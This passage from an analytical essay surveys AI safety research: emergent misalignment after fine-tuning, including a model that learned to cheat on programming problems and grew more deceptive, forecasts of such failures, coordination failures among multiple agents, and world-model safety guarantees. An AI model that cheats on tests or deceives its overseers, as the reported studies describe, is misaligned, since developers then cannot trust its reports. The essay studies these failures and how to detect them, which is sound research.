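Some of their results go beyond the cases that suggested this explanation. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on tests for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model also scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive. Monitoring the feature would have warned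 a developer in both cases.

However, Wang and colleagues found the feature using questions designed to elicit misbehaviour they already knew about. When they ranked features without those questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but they did not know whether they could have recognised which of the 100 mattered. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

Vetter and colleagues tested the explanation more strictly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. If activating a bad character were enough, fine-tuning on these documents should have caused misalignment. It did not reliably do so, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form or phrasing of the examples evidently matters too, which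 the persona explanation had not predicted.

The best evidence on prediction comes from forecasts made before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set would make a given failure significantly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For the final test, the researchers held back the five most capable models, along with data sets that the forecasting system had not seen.

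Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the team's own system scored 0.80. It combines four signals but relies almost entirely on one of them, how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind. They took that idea from the finding that a broadly bad character drives the effect. The persona explanation therefore helps to predict new cases, even though it is incomplete.

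A score of 0.80 still leaves many errors. The system was right about 70 per cent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, but only about 22 per cent of cases in the original test set were increases. If the system were equally accurate on both kinds of case, out of 1,000 fine-tuning runs it would flag about 154 of the 220 harmful ones and raise 234 false alarms. It also forecasts only the 16 listed failures, which Chen and colleagues measure with multiple-choice questions rather than in open conversation.

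*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so this activity may be another early signal.

Researchers now expect emergent misalignment in many settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 data sets that reportedly cause it. Within two years, emergent misalignment has therefore lost much of its emergent status in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, although no one has a complete account of any model's mechanisms. It is still unclear, more generally, how far the effects of training will spread. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore cannot assume that the effects of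 training will be as narrow or as broad as the training itself.

### Agents that meet after training

A developer may test one AI agent thoroughly and still not know what it will do among others. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define an emergent property as a difference between a specification's verdict on the whole group and its verdicts on the members. Write F for the specification, π₁ to πₙ for the agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions), and π for the policies running together. The property is emergent if

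F(π) ≠ F(π₁) and F(π₂) and … and F(πₙ).

They trace the difference to two approximations. Designers first divide a goal for the whole system into goals for individual agents, and may lose part of it in the process, as with Black and Koopman's remainder X. Each agent then learns a policy that meets its own goal only most of the time.

In one of their examples, two agents start in a small grid with a bottleneck between them, and each must pass through it to reach a target on the other side. An agent loses one point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It can observe its own position and its nearest target's, but not the other agent. Each can learn an efficient route alone, but if they reach the bottleneck together, neither has the information it needs to give way.

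Altmann and colleagues report failures both in agents that plan their routes and in agents that learn by trial and error. They propose adjusting the rewards or what the agents can observe. They also place this emergence in a category they describe as not predictable, which seems too strong for their own example. Anyone who draws both routes on one plan can see the conflict, much as a programmer can see that two processes might deadlock.

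In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language model agents meet in pairs and rewarded each pair that chose the same name. No agent could see the whole population, yet the population settled on a shared name. Some names won more often than others even when agents tested individually showed no preference. A small group of agents that always chose another name could change the convention.

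Tests of single agents would have missed that bias, however many were run. A simulation of the population revealed it without requiring a theory of how it would arise. But as in the air traffic simulations, somebody had to choose which outcome to record, and that choice is harder when agents exchange money, code and messages with strangers.

### Proving an AI system safe against a world model

All these methods rely on experiments, and a failure that no experiment triggers may go unnoticed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that dangerous AI systems need a quantitative guarantee instead. It would have three parts:

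- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

This is Zave and Jackson's formula with an AI system as the machine. The verifier can check the system's outputs without analysing the network's neurons. But this places heavy demands on the world model, which should cover all the system's potential future effects relevant to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible.

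Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model that somebody has proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the safety guarantee holds in every possible world.

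One objection is that the world is too complex and the model will omit whatever turns out to matter. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), pointing out that many feared threats involve physical and biological systems that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

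They make three replies to the general objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is sound if somebody knows ε, but unknown influences make ε hard to estimate. This was Hempel's difficulty with provisos.

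Their second reply is that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every way the system might do harm. A system can also do harm without planning to, as Altmann and colleagues' agents do when they fail to coordinate.

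Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, because people can examine and monitor assumptions that are written down. For example, a self-driving car's million safe miles are evidence of its future safety only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, and they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. But some approaches depend on fewer assumptions than others, and a speed limiter depends on fewer than a traffic forecast does.

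Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human actions instead of predicting one. This avoids the need for an accurate model of people but, as in the braking proof, too wide a set would rule out every useful system.

By late 2026, progress on the three parts was uneven. AI systems could write computer-checked proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, which makes the verifier look much more achievable than it did in 2024. There is no similar way to check whether a world model has left something out. Engineers can write adequate specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things. A guarantee that a chatbot will never give harmful advice is much further off, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it.
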